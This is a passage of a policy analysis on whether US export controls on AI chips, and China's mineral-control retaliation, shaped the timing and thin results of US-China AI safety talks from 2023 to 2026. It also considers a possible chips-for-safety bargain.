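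The three shortest gaps between a change in export controls and an AI meeting all followed a tightening, but each time the two governments were already planning the meeting. No chip rule is known to have stopped a planned AI meeting from taking place.

### Protests and retaliation, 2022 to early 2026

The United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, while Xi's visit to Woodside was being planned. He still made the trip, complained about the controls and agreed to the AI dialogue.

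China brought the dispute into the AI talks at the Geneva session the following May. The Biden administration had revoked some licences to sell chips to Huawei a week earlier, and it announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors on the day the delegations met. Neither government reported that Chinese officials had made cooperation on safety conditional on lifting the restrictions, and China agreed to a second round three months later.

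The export controls of December 2024 are the most likely case of pressure ending the talks, though not a strong one. By then, more than three months had passed without a date for the second round, and Biden had seven weeks left in office. China retaliated the next day by restricting mineral exports. Its order said that exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States were "not to be permitted in principle", according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

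In 2025 Washington both tightened and loosened its export rules, and neither produced an AI dialogue. That April, China required licences for rare-earth exports in response to American tariffs, not to the restriction on H20 chips. In late September, Washington extended its blacklist to companies mostly owned by blacklisted firms, and ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls. Trump said he saw no reason to meet Xi in South Korea as planned, but they met in Busan on 30 October, and each government suspended its new measure for a year. China's account of the meeting listed AI among promising subjects for cooperation, but no dialogue followed for months.

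The January 2026 rule would have been the best test of whether loosening export controls helps the talks if China had accepted the chips. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Stan, or about 750,000 in all. By July an American trade official put deliveries at "very few", and Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September. The presidents agreed on an AI dialogue four months after the rule, but the dialogue can hardly have been a reward for the chips, because Beijing was refusing them.

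### The accusation and the remote-access rule, September to November 2026

China came closest to linking the two subjects the day after the distillation accusation. Its commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused Washington of pursuing a "computing power monopoly". In the same statement, it recalled the presidents' agreement to hold an AI dialogue and offered "constructive and professional discussions" on the basis of equality, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The ministry did not say that the dialogue was at risk, though an American official could read the statement as a warning that it was.

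A dispute over smuggling was running at the same time. According to *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026), a report on the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had added uncertainty to the coming talks. The New York meeting took place on schedule.

Washington added to the pressure in October by ordering its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction". The U.S. and Chinese presidents were both in Shenzhen a month later.

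The 16 November rule dealt with rented computing. Overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. The rule took effect immediately, on the day Trump left for Asia.

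The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's department was therefore drafting a restriction on China's computing power while he led the AI talks. Six days before the rule came out, he had told his New York audience what he hoped the talks would achieve.

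Beijing responded on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry also said it departed from the presidents' consensus, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Both ministries used the summits as an argument against the rule, but neither reported statement threatens to stop the summits or mentions the AI dialogue.

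Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later does not mention chips either, though Xi asked the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. He was more direct on Taiwan, telling Trump to avoid "major disruptions" to the relationship.

China then passed up a chance to retaliate. Its one-year suspension of the 2024 minerals ban, agreed after Busan, was due to lapse on 27 November. Eight days after the chip rule, the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, who called this "continued goodwill and flexibility". The separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force.

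That month the United States and nine allies also signed a pact on AI supply chains. It resembles the "exclusive groups" that China's 2023 AI initiative opposed, but no AI talks are known to have been cancelled because of it, and the presidents are still due to meet in Miami.

### Did pressure bring China to the table?

The export controls may have made Beijing keener to keep talking, and the best evidence is the warmth of the Shenzhen meeting. Two days after the chip rule, Xi went to the airport to greet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and therefore has to stay close to Trump. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) adds that she thinks officials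 in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the administration.

But on this account Beijing wanted to talk to Trump about export controls, and AI safety was at most a way of keeping him friendly. The idea also fits poorly with the rest of the sequence, because no AI talks took place for 17 months after the December 2024 controls, and the presidents agreed on the present dialogue after controls were loosened.

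Unlike the sanctions Obama threatened in 2015, the remote-access rule is not tied to any demand, and the release announcing it lists nothing China could do to have it lifted. The rule's timing owed much to a domestic scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities are investigating over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. A rule written to close a loophole may still worry Beijing, but it is a poor way to seek concessions.

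### The trade and summit calendar

Scheduled meetings between leaders explain the timing of the talks much better than export controls do. Biden and Xi discussed AI in 2023 and 2024 because the APEC summits brought them together. The New York talks came four days before Xi met Trump at the White House, much as Reuters' sources had expected in July (AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). Bessent said that the officials in New York had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026).

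China's retaliation also seems to follow trade dates. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) noted that the new minerals deadline roughly matches the end of the trade truce on 10 January. Beijing could reimpose the ban soon after that date.

Mythos is the most likely reason AI was on the agenda in May 2026. The diplomatic calendar cannot explain it, because the two governments held several rounds of trade negotiations and a summit in 2025 without starting an AI dialogue.

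The meetings' survival is also weak evidence that pressure doesn't matter. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reports. If officials delay their harshest measures when relations are delicate, the record will contain few that could wreck a meeting. Beijing tolerated the rules Washington chose to issue, but it might have reacted differently to a complete ban on chip sales in the week of a summit.

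Beijing's choice of retaliation supports the same conclusion as the timing, at least for chips. It has answered chip controls mostly with mineral controls, and has reserved suspending talks for other disputes, above all Taiwan. Mineral controls put pressure on American companies and give Washington a reason to bargain, whereas cancelling an AI meeting would have deprived China of a chance to be heard and done very little harm to the United States.

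### Did pressure keep the results thin?

The results were thin. *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance* (Rao, 2026) lists minor trade concessions, more student visas and two pandas for Atlanta. The AI dialogue and the incident channel were left undefined. Chip disputes could have contributed to this. They took up time at the one-day Geneva meeting, and a government that expects new restrictions within weeks has reason to hold back anything it might want to trade later.

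Yet the talks produced no better results after Washington eased its export controls. The May summit, four months after the H200 decision, produced no signed text on AI. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the most solid commitment so far, came after two years of tightening controls.

The tariff talks, which cover farm products and other goods unrelated to chips, have also been slow. After Shenzhen, the two governments still had no start date for tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's imports, according to China Money Network. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls. Since even the easier talks moved slowly, chip pressure is probably not the main reason the AI talks did.

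American reluctance is another reason the agreement was modest. Just after the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An administration with this view would want a modest agreement even if China had no complaint about chips. The Chinese negotiators blamed a shortage of time.

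So pressure may have made the results somewhat less substantial, but its effect can't be separated from these other causes by looking at the order of events. A better test would be a long period without new restrictions in which the same officials worked through the same list. If they still hadn't defined a serious incident after several meetings, Beijing's complaints about chips would be a weak explanation for the lack of progress.

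### Chips in exchange for a safety promise

Neither government has publicly offered this trade. According to the Carnegie commentary, Washington rejected "chips for safety" in 2024, which suggests that the idea had at least come up. In 2026 American officials kept the subjects apart. Washington left its high-tech chips out of the September trade talks to protect its technological advantage, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). Beijing may still consider the matter open, since ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) lists technology restrictions among the questions that the short truce extension postponed to the next round.

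Washington has traded access to chips for rare-earth magnets, though. When it let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Lutnick said the decision was part of the magnet deal. American factories needed the magnets within weeks and could see whether they arrived, whereas a safety promise is less urgent and much harder to verify.

A trade for safety promises would work only if Washington offered something China wants, and China no longer seems to want the H200. Bessent said after Shenzhen that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but spoke of a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies built their own supply, AsiaOne reports. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. If Beijing turns down 750,000 chips that it can have without any safety promise, it will not make a promise to get them. Washington would have to offer better chips or chipmaking tools, which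 it least wants to sell.

Washington would have to be able to check the safety commitment before delivering its side of the deal. Published test results are one possibility, because anyone could see whether the Chinese developers that had released none had started publishing them. A limit on training would be more valuable but would need inspectors.

Delivery would also have to be reversible. Rented computing suits this better than exported hardware because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. The November rule restricts such access, but it also requires data centres to identify their customers. Washington could use that information to license named Chinese companies for a few months at a time, renewing the licences only while Beijing kept its commitments.

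Congress might soon limit what Trump can promise on export controls. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, according to ABC News. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for strict controls from January. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider whether an American offer made in December would still stand by the end of spring.

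Justifying a control by national security makes all of this harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its rule keeps sensitive technology from being used in ways that threaten American security. If that is true, a Chinese promise to test models before release doesn't make the chips any safer to sell, because the Chinese army could still use them. If Washington turns out to be willing to trade the control away, Guo's complaint that it stretches the idea of national security too far looks justified. Allies would notice too, because some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools, and those governments would be asking their companies to give up sales for a rule that Washington might abandon in a deal.

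Chinese officials regard the controls as illegitimate, so they would expect credit for accepting the chips, while the Americans would expect something in return for supplying them.

Still, both governments have already traded controls that they defended on security grounds, and at Busan they suspended two of them together. China's handling of its minerals ban may be the more useful precedent, because Beijing lifted the general ban for fixed periods but kept the ban on military users. Washington could similarly suspend a limit on commercial computing for two months while keeping military buyers blacklisted. Separating civilian from military use would be much harder to enforce for computing power than for gallium, because a civilian company can rent chips and run an army's model on them the same day.
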